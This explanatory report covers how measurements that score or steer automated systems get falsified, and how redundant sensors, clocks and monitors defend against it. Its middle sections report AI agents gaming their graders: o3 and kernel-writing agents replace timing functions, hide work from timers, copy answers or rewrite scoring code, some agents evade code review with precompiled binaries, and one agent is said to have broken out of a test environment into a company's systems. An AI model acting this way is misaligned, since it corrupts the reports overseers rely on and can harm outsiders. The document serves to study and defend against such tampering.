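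The gain from tampering can also grow without any action by the instrument's owner. Météo-France installed its station to measure the weather, which required only modest protection. Then strangers bet $1.4 million on two days of its readings. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway, Hallali told Insurance Journal, so tampering to win a bet could also endanger aircraft. A company that relies on a public feed can't judge the risk of tampering from its own payments alone, because it doesn't know who else stands to gain or lose money from the same readings.

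### Agents that trade or pay

Suppose the cold-store agent pays hauliers automatically and deducts $2,000 if the highest temperature recorded in a lorry passes 4 °C. The haulier then has a reason to keep the probe cold, and anyone at the warehouse who benefits from lower bills has a reason to warm it. One warm minute beside an open door costs the haulier $2,000, even if the pallets barely warm. If the agent instead deducts $10 for each minute above the limit, falsifying a minute's reading changes the payment by only $10. It also fits the purpose better, because the harm to food depends on how long it stays warm.

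Frequent automatic payments can turn small errors into large losses. A new five-minute contract opens 288 times a day, so an agent that loses $50 on each one to a manipulated price loses $14,400 before anyone reads the daily report. The agent could pay small sums at once and hold larger ones until people have had time to challenge the reading. A daily limit on payments triggered by any one feed would also cap the total loss. These precautions matter more if the money is hard to recover, and the Mango case suggests that a court may not treat a manipulated price as a false statement to the software that accepted it.

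An AI agent may also end up manipulating a price. If its owner tells it to maximise trading profit and lets it trade both Bitcoin and bets on Bitcoin's price, it can raise its score by buying a bet and then moving the price, without breaking into anything or altering a log. In the corrupt-reward model, the observed reward is the profit and the true reward is whatever the owner would approve of. Dai and colleagues could see accounts but not who controlled them, so they couldn't tell how many of the 821 were already run by software. An owner can prevent this particular kind of manipulation by barring the agent from trading any asset whose price settles a contract it holds.

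## Do AI systems tamper with the measurements that score them?

Researchers have caught AI agents altering the timers and tests that scored them. They found this in the agents' command records, since an agent under test usually leaves a record of every command it ran.

Many of the clearest cases involve writing fast kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs). These chips do most of the calculation in modern AI, and a slow kernel wastes expensive hardware, so AI companies now use agents to write faster ones.

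### When running time is the score

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe how the company Makora trained a model on measured running times. A kernel that fails to compile or gives the wrong output earns nothing. A correct kernel earns a reward of

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - 0.8)}}, \qquad s = \frac{t_{\text{baseline}}}{t_{\text{kernel}}}$$

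where $s$ is how many times faster it runs than a standard compiler's version. A kernel that only matches the compiler earns 0.55, and one that is twice as fast earns 0.77. If the timer reported a tenth of the true time, the kernel that only matched the compiler would earn more than 0.999. The clock is as much a part of this objective as the thermometer is of the cold-store agent's, and training would reinforce whatever had made the clock wrong.

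The timer is exposed because it often runs alongside the code it measures. In a simple test, a single Python process loads, runs and times the submitted program. Python lets any code in a process replace functions that the rest of the process uses, including those that read the clock.

Timing work on a GPU adds another weakness. The main processor hands work to the GPU and moves on before it is done, so the timing code has to wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. If the handover takes 0.01 milliseconds and the calculation takes 2 milliseconds, a timer that stops at the handover makes the kernel look 200 times faster than it is.

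A model can also cheat without touching the timer. Tehrani and colleagues found six kinds of cheating, all of which faked the work instead. For example, some programs called the existing routine that the model was supposed to replace, so the timer accurately timed code that the model hadn't written.

### What o3 did in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, describes similar behaviour in OpenAI's model o3. METR is a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, and a grader compared the kernel's output with a correct answer. o3's program searched the running grader for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step in which the timer waits for the GPU, so the grader couldn't measure the real running time.

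Taking the answer was cheating but did not affect the clock, whereas disabling the wait was tampering because it made the clock's reading false. In other runs, o3 made the grader treat any output as equal to the correct answer, or replaced the scoring program with one that always gave full marks. Everitt and colleagues would class replacing the scoring program as tampering with the reward function itself.

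METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs by an earlier version of o3 on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 cheated in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program, though the tasks were also harder.

Misunderstanding the user's intention doesn't explain all of this tampering. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the kernel task fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences.

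o3 gained nothing from METR's scores, since METR wasn't training it. METR takes its cheating as evidence that o3 had learned in training that cheating earns reward. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores. It knows of only one person who cheated the way the models did, though on rare occasions people started their clocks late.

### How many submissions altered the timer

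Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) give a more detailed count in *SOL-ExecBench*. Their benchmark contains 235 kernel-writing problems, and they ran a team of AI agents on every problem to get strong solutions to compare others against. Their checks rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits.

| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions | Was the measured time true? |
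|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated less precisely than the task required | 259 | 6.4% | Yes |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | No |
| Ran work where the timer didn't record it | 100 | 2.5% | No |
| Reused a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% | Yes |
| Other exploits | 29 | 0.7% | Varied |

At least 234 submissions, or 5.8%, therefore produced a false time. In the most common exploit, the submission did an easier calculation, which the timer measured correctly. An easier calculation is sometimes legitimate, and Lin and colleagues allow lower precision on some problems if the result is accurate enough.

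These figures come from one system that was optimizing hard for speed, so they don't show how often AI models in general alter timers. They are also shares of submissions, so one persistent agent could account for many of the exploits. They exclude exploits that the checks missed.

### Guarding the timer

Lin and colleagues added several guards. To detect replaced timing functions, their test program records where the important ones sit in memory and checks after each run that they haven't moved. It also counts the threads that a submission starts, supplies new inputs and forbids extra GPU work queues. A language model reads the code before it runs.

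Some submissions got around the code review by including precompiled machine code, which a reviewer can't check by reading the source. New exploits still appear occasionally, so a person reviews any solution before it becomes a baseline. The ban on extra work queues also blocks a legitimate way to make some programs run faster.

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar benchmark for Huawei's AI chips. The benchmark protects its measurement tools while a submission is installed and run, and rejects the result if those tools can no longer be trusted. It credits a kernel for speed only if the measured work can be traced to that kernel running on the chip.

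This leaves some of the same gaps. The benchmark restricts programs that use several work queues because it can't yet monitor all the queues reliably, and it leaves precompiled code to human reviewers. An optional second test with fresh inputs would expose a program that reuses a stored answer, but it is off by default. Gao and colleagues don't reveal exactly what triggers their checks, which makes the checks harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to assess.

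A more thorough fix is to move the timer into a separate process. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes 31 tasks from real changes to popular AI software. It installs each new kernel in that software and, where possible, runs a whole language model with it. A separate program sends the model a request and times the reply.

The kernel can't replace functions in the other process. Moving work to another queue doesn't help either. If the reply waits for the hidden work, the measured time includes it. Otherwise, the output is likely to be wrong and fail the accuracy test. The argument is convincing, but Huang and colleagues don't report trying known exploits against their benchmark.

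Timing the whole system also makes it harder to see what one kernel contributes. If the kernel normally takes a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole system speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

When a kernel that takes 5% of the time becomes twice as fast, the whole system speeds up by only 2.6%. The benchmark's measurements varied by about 1% between runs, which could easily hide a smaller improvement. An organisation may want one timer close to the kernel for precision and another outside it to check that the gain is real.

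### Faster than the hardware allows

Another check asks whether the reported time is physically possible. A chip can do only so many calculations a second and move only so much data, so the shortest possible time for a task is

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{calculations needed}}{\text{calculations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes to move}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the limit is 0.06 milliseconds. They score a kernel by comparing its time $T$ with this limit and with the time of a baseline solution, $T_b$:

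$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\min}}{(T - T_{\min}) + (T_b - T_{\min})}$$

Suppose the baseline takes 0.12 milliseconds and a new kernel takes just as long.

| Time the timer reports | Score | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 ms (true) | 0.50 | Possible |
| 0.07 ms (false) | 0.86 | Possible |
| 0.01 ms (false) | None until reviewed | Impossible |

Unlike the holder of a chip whose location is being checked, a program that controls its own timer can make its answer seem faster than it was. The check catches this only when the false time is below the limit. The agents' median score was 0.73, which in this example means a true time of about 0.08 milliseconds, so even good kernels leave some room for a false time that passes the check.

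The calculated limit can also be wrong. Lin and colleagues calculate it from the size of the data, not its contents, so a kernel that exploits repeated values might beat it without cheating. In both benchmarks, a time below the limit is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. Gao and colleagues list an error in the limit among the possible explanations, alongside an exploit.

### When every measurement looks right

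Checking readings against physical limits won't reveal tampering if all the readings are plausible. If the cold store had several probes, somebody might notice that one reading differed from the others, unless the agent had falsified them all.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome hidden from the detector. When every measurement is "yes", the example is a "real positive" if the outcome is good and a "fake positive" if it is bad.

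In the simplest set, the text is a short program in which a robber tries to take a diamond from a vault. The measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber's code replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock after other code has falsified the shine and the description.

Another set contains stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit. In one, the AI has two months to make $5 billion and instead decides to forge the company's bank website and transaction records. The other two sets cover edited texts and computer functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong.

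The detector learns from trusted examples, which are simple enough that people know the measurements are correct. It is also given harder examples that include the measurements but not the true outcomes. Researchers then test how often it scores a random real positive higher than a random fake one. Random guessing would do this half the time, and a perfect detector would do it every time.

One method for detecting tampering uses examples where the tampering only partly worked. If some measurements are positive and others are negative, something has probably gone wrong. The researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements, then train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise these disagreements. They hope the same warning signs will appear when all the measurements have been tampered with and agree.

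This method did best on the profit stories but was still far from perfect, while a model trained on the true outcomes was almost never wrong. On the diamond set, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write that none of the four came close to a model that had seen the true outcomes, but their summary table lists all four as coming close.

None of the methods did significantly better than the baselines on the computer functions, which Roger and colleagues consider the most realistic set. The test results there were also hard for the models to predict, and the set contains no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind. An agent skilled enough never to leave such evidence would cause the same difficulty in practice.

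Later work on real agents has instead made progress by using a second language model to read what the agent did. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, found this highly effective at spotting cheating on clearly stated programming problems. Adding tests that the agent hadn't seen helped very little.

METR compared such a monitor with a simpler method, in which people inspected unusually high scores. On one set of runs, the monitor found four cases of cheating and the inspection found three, with two cases in common. If each method misses cases independently of the other, a standard estimate of the true total is

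$$\frac{4 \times 3}{2} = 6$$

The two methods together found five cases of cheating, so both probably missed about one more. This estimate is based on very few cases, and it would be too low if both methods tend to miss the same well-hidden cheating.

If developers penalise a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor can't detect. METR cites experiments in which this happened, and suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and then fixing them.

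### How much cheating involves tampering

Gabor and colleagues tested three coding agents from 2025 that could edit the files testing their programs or write the expected answers into their code, and counted the two behaviors separately. On 145 clearly stated problems, OpenAI's Codex wrote the answers into its code 0.7% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Code 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI never. Only Gemini CLI changed a test file to affect the result, and it did so once.

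Nine other problems had faulty tests that rejected some valid answers. The agents hard-coded the expected answers on 22% to 44% of these problems, a much higher rate than when an honest solution could pass, but none of them altered the tests.

Other evaluators also count many things besides tampering. NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent gets information about the answer that it wasn't supposed to have. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the permitted scope of a test. It treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. All five models in its cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

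It can be hard to tell what counts as tampering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested whether a customer-service agent would send its rating link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones. Every rating would be genuine, but the average would be too high. This fits the definition of tampering because the agent would change how the reading relates to the truth.

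The same study suggests training is part of the cause. In four pairs of models, the version trained by reinforcement learning to reason exploited flaws in its tasks between 32% and 170% more often than the version before that training. Telling models not to exploit a particular flaw made them do it much less often but didn't stop them completely. The study tested older models, such as Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.

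### Current rates

The most recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. For 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table takes its figure for Gemini 4 Neon from Gray Swan and its other figures from two news reports, Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

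| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates clearly depend heavily on the choice of model, but they don't measure tampering alone. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer together with crossing forbidden boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The deletion did free up space, so the measurement was accurate.

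The test results also don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use, and nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for that. The rate would depend partly on how often agents get the chance. If one job in 100 offered an opportunity like those in the tests, and agents took it as often as they did in the tests, Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat in about four jobs out of 10,000 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 63. Agents may also behave differently in real work, especially if they treat a test as a puzzle in which any solution is allowed.

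An AI system that cheats on a test can harm outsiders. According to InternetUA, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Whoever sets the task largely determines how often AI agents have a chance to tamper with a timer. Most office work isn't scored on speed, but a company that trains or selects agents by measured speed, using a timer the agents can access, gives them that chance on every job.

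## When do redundant signals protect an objective?

A company that doubts the timer inside an agent's process can add a second timer outside the process and compare the two. The cold store's owner could likewise install more thermometers. Suppose the agent uses the median reading from three thermometers, and the air in the room has warmed to 9 °C.

| Case | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
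| All three true | 9 °C | 9 °C | 9 °C | 9 °C |
| One false | 3 °C | 9 °C | 9 °C | 9 °C |
| Two false | 3 °C | 3 °C | 9 °C | 3 °C |
| Shared gateway subtracts 6 °C | 3 °C | 3 °C | 3 °C | 3 °C |

One false probe out of three can't do much harm, because the median stays between the two true readings. Khronos and the price feeds behind the Bitcoin bets discard or ignore extreme values for the same reason.

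Two false probes make the median wrong if they err in the same direction. (If one read 3 °C and the other 15 °C, the median would still be the true 9 °C.) In the third row, the true probe disagrees with the other two, so a technician who replaces whichever sensor disagrees will remove the only one that works. In the last row, all the probes agree, so the technician would replace none of them.

### How many false sources a group can tolerate

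The answer depends on the task. Here $k$ is the largest number of sources that may be false, and $n$ is the total number.

| Task | Requirement | Sources needed if one may be false |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, one value | $n \geq 2k + 1$ | 3 |
| Clocks that set themselves by each other, without signatures | $n \geq 3k + 1$ | 4 |
| The same clocks, with signatures | $n \geq 2k + 1$ | 3 |
| Following a changing system | Its state stays observable after removing any $2k$ sensors | Depends on which sensors |

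The agent in the cold store collects every reading itself, so each probe gives it only one value, and a simple majority of true readings is enough to protect the objective.

In a group of clocks, each clock reads the others, so a faulty one can send them different times. Suppose clock A shows 12:00, clock B shows 12:02, and faulty clock C sends 11:58 to A and 12:04 to B. If A and B each take the median of the three times they have, A stays at 12:00 and B stays at 12:02. A and B can repeat this forever without getting any closer together.

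A fourth clock, D, which works properly and shows 12:01, lets A and B move closer together. Each now discards the earliest and latest of its four times and takes the midpoint of the other two. A moves to 12:00:30 and B to 12:01:30, which halves the gap between them.

*Optimal Clock Synchronization with Signatures* (Lenzen and Loss, 2022) explains that without signatures, clocks can be synchronised only if fewer than a third of them are faulty, because a faulty clock can send different values to different listeners. Signatures raise the limit to just under half, because listeners can show each other the signed messages they received from a clock and ignore that clock if the messages conflict. Roughtime uses signatures in a similar way to expose a server that gives a false time.

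The extra tolerance can make the clocks agree less closely, depending on how fast messages travel. Suppose messages between working clocks take 9 to 10 milliseconds, but messages to or from a faulty clock can take as little as 2. Lenzen and Loss prove that a protocol which tolerates a third or more faulty clocks then can't guarantee an expected disagreement below about 5.3 milliseconds, two thirds of the 8-millisecond difference between the fastest and slowest messages. A protocol without signatures can tolerate only fewer than a third, but the speed of messages to or from faulty clocks doesn't affect its precision. A network designer who wants both high tolerance and high precision therefore has to control how quickly an attacker's messages can arrive.

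### Following a system over time

A controller often needs more information than its sensors measure directly. For example, it may need both the temperature of a room and how fast the room is warming. A single probe can supply both if the controller compares readings an hour apart. Engineers call a system observable if its readings over time are enough to work out its whole state.

A system is $k$-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any $k$ sensors. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) explain in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* that when $k$ sensors may give false readings and there is no noise, the system's state can be recovered exactly if and only if the system is $2k$-sparse observable.

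To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose that two possible states of the store, "cold" and "warm", would give identical readings once some set of $2k$ sensors is removed, and that the removed sensors are split into two groups of $k$. The same data could then come from a cold store where the first group falsely shows warm readings, or from a warm store where the second group falsely shows cold readings, so no calculation can tell the two cases apart.

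Now suppose the system stays observable after any $2k$ sensors are removed. If two explanations of the data each have at most $k$ false sensors, at least $n - 2k$ sensors are true under both, and those sensors are enough to determine the state. Both explanations must therefore describe the same state.

*Secure State Estimation* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, shows that when the state is a single number that every sensor measures, the condition reduces to $2k + 1$ sensors, which is again a simple majority. In other systems, $2k + 1$ sensors in total may not be enough. A cold store with two separate rooms might have four probes in one and a single probe in the other. If the single probe is false, no other probe can contradict it, even though five probes in the same room could tolerate two false ones. To tolerate even one false probe anywhere, each room needs three.

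Mishra and colleagues relate these conditions to error-correcting codes, which need more redundancy to correct an error than to detect one. Three probes in one room are enough to correct one false reading. If two are false, the third still differs from them, which reveals an error but not which reading to believe.

Checking whether a large plant meets the condition is laborious. If three of its 20 sensors may be false, an engineer would have to consider 38,760 ways of removing six. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a review, notes that the time needed for such checks grows combinatorially.

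### Telling false readings from noise

Real sensors never agree exactly, so a small disagreement isn't evidence of tampering. Mishra and colleagues account for this by running a Kalman filter on every group of $n - k$ sensors. The filter is a standard method that updates an estimate as noisy readings arrive. The researchers accept a group if its readings stay consistent with the group's own estimate over a long enough period, allowing for the usual noise.

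Three probes form three pairs to test. If at most one probe is false, every pair includes at least one true probe. A false probe can therefore be part of an accepted pair only if it stays close to the truth on average, which limits the damage.

Over a long period, the average error will almost certainly be no worse than that of a filter using the least informative group of $n - k$ true sensors. No method can guarantee better, because the false sensors might supply no useful information. But the method takes a lot of computing. With 20 sensors and five possibly false, there are 15,504 groups, so the researchers also developed a faster search.

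### Recovering the truth when most sensors are false

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that the usual limit of one half is too conservative. A simple case shows why it might be possible to recover the true value even when most sensors are wrong. If five noise-free probes read 9, 9, 3, 5 and 6 °C, and at least two are correct, the true temperature must be 9 °C, because no other value appears twice.

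Liu's main numerical example applies this idea to a system with six sensors, four of them false. The system's state consists of four numbers, which can be calculated from any one sensor's readings over four time steps. Liu calculated the state from each sensor separately. The two true sensors gave identical answers, and the other four all gave different ones.

The method needs several conditions:

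- The system follows a known linear model without noise, so that true sensors agree exactly.
- The same sensors stay false throughout.
- With $k$ false sensors, the system stays observable after removing any $k + 1$.
- The false readings don't agree on a rival state often enough to compete with the true one.

It is reasonable to assume that the same sensors stay false, because compromising a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. The last condition is the weakest. If the five probes read 9, 9, 3, 3 and 3 °C, the most common value, 3 °C, is wrong, and there is no way to tell from the readings alone.

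This also explains why *Sparsity in control problems*, published a year later, still calls estimation impossible when more than half the sensors are under attack. That limit applies to a method that must work whatever the false readings are. Liu's method can succeed beyond that limit when the false readings don't agree with each other, but it isn't guaranteed to. Liu considers it very hard for an attacker to make them agree. In a cold store, false readings could agree by accident if a faulty gateway kept repeating the same old value for three probes.

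When the $2k$ condition fails, the agent can consider every state that fits the readings instead of choosing one. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) points out that an earlier voting method does not apply here. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) derives conditions under which a system stays safe from every starting state that fits the readings. In the last example, with up to three false probes, running the compressors is safe whether the room is at 9 °C or 3 °C, as long as extra cooling does no harm.

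### Why readings that agree can all be wrong

All these limits count false sources without asking why they are false. A common-mode error can make every source false at once. If $x$ is the true temperature, $c$ is an error shared by all the probes and $e_i$ is the small error of probe $i$, then

$$r_i = x + c + e_i, \qquad r_i - r_j = e_i - e_j$$

The shared error $c$ cancels when the agent compares two readings, so any check based only on differences between probes gives the same result whether $c$ is zero or −6 °C. Adding more probes of the same kind doesn't change that.

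Rare shared faults can also cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose each probe has a 1% chance of being badly wrong on a given day, independently of the others, and the gateway they share has a 0.1% chance. Assume the worst case, in which faulty probes always err in the same direction.

| Number of probes | Chance that independent faults mislead the median | Chance including the gateway |
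|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |

Going from one probe to three removes most of the risk. Going from three to five makes independent faults about 30 times rarer but reduces the total risk by less than a quarter, because the gateway now accounts for nearly all of it. These figures are illustrative and cover only accidents. A tamperer can target the shared component, so it can account for much more of the risk than its failure record suggests.

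### A drone swarm that drifts together

Drones that fly in a group can check their satellite-based positions against one another. Each drone reports the position its receiver calculates, and the drones measure the distances between them over a separate radio link. If one drone reports a false position, that position doesn't match the measured distances.

*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, August 2026) examines attacks that apply the same false shift to every drone. If every reported position moves 10 metres east, the distances between them stay the same, so the shared error cancels, as it does for the probes.

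The researchers tested a published type of detector that looks for positions incompatible with the measured distances, and set it to raise false alarms on 5% of normal flights. It flagged one of 60 spoofed flights, or 1.7%. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. The result fits the theory that this detector can't distinguish spoofed flights from normal ones.

In the study, some of the drones also have an independent estimate of their position that doesn't use satellites, such as one from a camera that recognises landmarks on the ground. A detector can pick up the shift if the satellite position drifts away from this second estimate. But the second estimate may drift too, which limits the shifts that the detector can pick up.

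Suppose the anchor can drift by up to $\gamma$ centimetres per second over a flight of length $T$. It can then be off by $\gamma T$ on a perfectly normal flight, so the alarm has to ignore differences up to that size. Now suppose a false satellite drift of speed $v$ starts at time $t_s$. In the worst case the anchor drifts in the same direction and hides part of it, leaving a difference of $v(T - t_s) - \gamma T$. This exceeds the alarm limit only if

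$$v > \frac{2\gamma}{1 - t_s/T}$$

If the false drift begins a quarter of the way through the flight, the limit is about 2.67 times the anchor's own drift. In simulation, Park and Yoo measured a limit of 2.66 times the anchor's drift plus a constant 1.3 centimetres per second. They attribute the constant to noise in the anchor's readings, so the limit is above zero even for an anchor that doesn't drift. The formula describes one kind of detector and a steady false drift, so it doesn't apply to every possible defence.

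Anchors also let the swarm work out its true position, because the distances between drones give only the shape of the formation. Three trustworthy anchors that aren't in a straight line are enough to locate every drone. In simulations with eight drones and four anchors, the satellite positions drifted by about 10 metres, but the method located the drones that had no anchor with a median error of 0.39 metres.

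The anchors are themselves a group of sources, so the earlier limits apply to them too. In another set of simulations, the error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the anchors were false, but rose to 2.27 metres when half were false and there was no majority to rely on. Shared errors were also harmful. When Park and Yoo introduced joint anchor failures at a rate of 10%, the detection score fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.17.

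A monitor can also detect a common shift without an anchor, by comparing each drone's satellite and motion-sensor readings. One such monitor raised an alarm in all 20 spoofed flights at every speed tested, but it also raised false alarms in one in ten normal flights and couldn't give the drones their true positions.

The perfectly common shift is partly an idealisation. In a follow-up from November 2026, Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, explain that a transmitter a few kilometres away can't exactly imitate a satellite 20,000 km away. Its signal spreads out in a noticeably curved front. If the transmitter is at distance $d$, a drone at distance $q$ from the centre of the swarm, measured across the signal's path, receives the signal later than the centre does by the equivalent of

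$$\frac{q^2}{2d}$$

which is about 20 cm for a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter 5 km away. The calculated positions hide this difference, but the raw arrival times still contain it. With 16 simulated drones in straight flight, a test based on the raw measurements detected spoofing in 13% to 60% of ten-second periods. An earlier countermeasure based on positions managed at most 5%.

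Both studies are simulations, with no real swarm or radio transmissions, and some of the anchors were artificial readings with added noise. The cancellation of a common shift follows from the equations, so it doesn't depend on the simulation. The field performance of the anchors and the arrival-time test is much less certain.

### When one sensor dominates the others

Self-driving cars combine several kinds of sensor, which should be harder to mislead together than a row of identical probes. The combining software is called sensor fusion. It doesn't usually take a vote. A Kalman filter instead gives each source a weight that depends on how uncertain it seems. In the simplest case, the weight of a new reading is

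$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the uncertainty of the car's current estimate and $R$ is that of the reading. If the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway towards the reading. If the current estimate is nine times as uncertain, it moves 90% of the way.

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020), the study that introduced FusionRipper, tested how well sensor fusion resists satellite spoofing. It used positioning software from Baidu's Apollo system, which combines satellite readings, motion sensors and lidar readings matched to a map. The researchers looked for the largest position error that spoofing could cause, and 71% of the results were still below 50 cm. A car would have to be more than 90 cm off course to leave the road, so fusion usually helped.

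A few results exceeded two metres. In all of them, the software's position estimate had been relatively uncertain, so the false satellite reading got a large weight and pulled the estimate towards it. Fusion software also rejects readings that are far from its current estimate, so once that estimate was wrong, the software began to reject the other sources, including those that were still correct. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect.

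The car still had several independent sensors when this happened, but one of them effectively determined the result. A good average is weak evidence of security because a single bad period can put a car off the road. The study is from 2020 and replayed recorded sensor data, so it doesn't show how current cars would perform.

More recent surveys suggest that the problem needs further testing. Zhang and colleagues trace how a false reading travels through a vehicle's software. Many of the attacks they examine, including satellite spoofing, can affect the vehicle only if the targeted sensor dominates the fusion. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on perception in self-driving cars. Only six studies covered attacks at the fusion stage. Sixteen proposed defences designed for several sensors or for fusion, but often without evidence that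 the fusion could handle the attack in question.

A single cause outside the vehicle can also disrupt different sensors. Khan and colleagues cite work in which specially made objects interfered with a camera, a lidar and a radar at the same time. The three sensors use different physics, but all were sensing the same object.

### Checking satellite time against other clocks

A false satellite position usually comes with a false time, because a receiver calculates both from the same signals. Spanghero and Papadimitratos (2023), in *Detecting GNSS misbehavior leveraging secure heterogeneous time sources*, use this to check the receiver against other clocks. Their system has three kinds:

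- Roughtime checks the first time the receiver produces after it is switched on, when the device has no recent time of its own to compare.
- Servers with Network Time Security provide a more precise check while the device is online.
- Oscillators inside the device cover the periods between checks, including those without an internet connection.

The system normally uses satellite time because it is the most accurate. If another source gives a different time, the system switches to the most trusted source, even if that source is less precise. Clocks inside the device's casing count as trusted, assuming nobody has tampered with the hardware, but network time counts as trusted only if cryptography protects it.

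The sources detect different sizes of error. A network clock accurate to a few milliseconds could not show the 10-microsecond jump in the earlier example of rebroadcast signals. An oscillator that gains or loses one microsecond a minute could show a sudden jump of that size, but not the same change spread over an hour, because the oscillator itself might drift by 60 microseconds in that time. The network clock can limit how far such a slow change goes, but only to within milliseconds.

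Spanghero and Papadimitratos acknowledge that their method would miss an attack that changed the position without changing the time. To their knowledge, no attacker can do this in practice. Even so, a correct time is weaker evidence about position than a separate position reading.

Authentication also doesn't make the network clocks independent of the satellites, since many stratum 1 servers get their time from them. If such a server is in the same building as the device, one false satellite signal could mislead both, and the server would authenticate the false time. A server in another country, or one connected to an atomic clock, would be a much better check.

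### Judging whether sources are independent

The owner of a cold store can start with past errors. If $n$ probes are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent probes. Ten probes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8, and no number of extra probes would bring the total above two.

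But low correlation between past errors doesn't prove independence. Two probes may show unrelated errors for ten years because the gateway they share hasn't failed in that time. The owner also has to trace each measuring chain and look for anything that appears in more than one.

| Possible check on an air probe | What the two still share |
|---|---|
| Another air probe on the same gateway | The air, the gateway and the log |
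| A probe inside a pallet on the same gateway | The gateway and the log |
| The compressors' electricity use, from the power company's meter | Perhaps only the log, but the agent needs a model to turn electricity use into temperature |
| An inspector's own thermometer | Very little, if the agent doesn't handle the inspector's report |

The search for shared dependencies should include power supplies, software updates, calibration equipment and the people who can change the readings. Two sensors from different manufacturers aren't independent if one administrator account controls both. The owner can also disconnect a gateway during maintenance and see which readings stop. If they include a reading that the wiring diagram shows as independent of that gateway, the diagram is wrong.

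Adding a different kind of source often helps more than adding another of the same kind. In Park and Yoo's first study, a fault shared by all the anchors looked the same as a false shift in the satellite signals. Adding one reference of a different type was enough to tell the two apart in all 40 simulated cases.

The most independent source is rarely the most convenient. An inspector who visits once a week can show that a probe has been wrong for days, but food that warms by 1 °C an hour will have spoiled long before the visit. The electricity meter gives less direct evidence, but it could reveal within an hour or two that the compressors are off while the log still shows 3 °C.

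## What should a system do when it doubts a signal?

Suppose the power company's meter shows that the compressors have been off for two hours, but the log still reads 3 °C. The agent has good reason to doubt the log, but it doesn't know how warm the food is, and the food keeps warming while the agent decides. It has four options, and each can be the wrong one.

| Response | In the cold store | When it is dangerous |
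|---|---|---|
| Continue on stored estimates | Run the compressors from a model of the building | The false signal has already corrupted the estimates, or the doubt lasts too long |
| Narrow what the system may do | Use the fixed schedule and suspend automatic payments | The remaining actions still depend on the doubted signal |
| Stop | Switch everything off | Stopping does harm, or somebody wants the stop |
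| Ask a person | Page an engineer | The engineer sees the same false log, or has too many other alarms |

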